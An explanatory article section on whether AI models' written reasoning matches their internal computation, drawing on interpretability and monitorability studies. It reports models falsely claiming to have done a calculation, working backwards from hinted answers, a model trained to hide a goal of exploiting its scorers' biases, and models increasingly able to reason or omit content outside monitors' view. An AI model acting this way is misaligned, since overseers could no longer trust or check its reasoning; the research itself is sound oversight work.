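### What models write about their own reasoning

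Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic compared this text with the model's computation on a few problems to see whether it described how the model reached its answer. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it had first found the square root of 64. The researchers saw this intermediate step inside the network, so the written reasoning was faithful in this respect.

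When a problem needed the cosine of a large number, which Claude can't easily work out, it sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign that it had. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that led to the hinted answer. A reader who saw only the text would have had trouble telling these cases from the square root problem.

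Anthropic also studied a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit the biases of the programs that scored its answers. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but Anthropic found features related to those biases inside the network.

These examples show that both faithful and invented reasoning occur, but not how often each occurs. To measure the rate directly, researchers would have to know how a model solved a representative sample of problems, but Anthropic's method gave readable results for only a minority of prompts. The examples also come from models that are well over a year old.

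More recent studies measure how much a model can work out without writing anything down. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the writing must contribute something to the answer. If it can, the written steps may play no part in producing the answer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, measured this with mathematics problems. Its results of 2 December 2026 indicate that models can now solve much harder problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

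AISI also asked models to leave specific things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly instructed to do this, so the test doesn't show how often they leave things out unprompted. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats both results as bad news for overseeing models by reading their reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

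The trend will probably continue, because it seems to be a side effect of making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect.

Researchers can apply the logic of the swap test to written reasoning by altering one step and checking whether the final answer changes to match. On a problem that a model can solve only by writing out its reasoning, the altered step should lead to a wrong answer. On one of the 40-minute problems, GPT-6 Astra might still give the right answer despite the altered step, and we would then learn little from its written steps about how it reached that answer.
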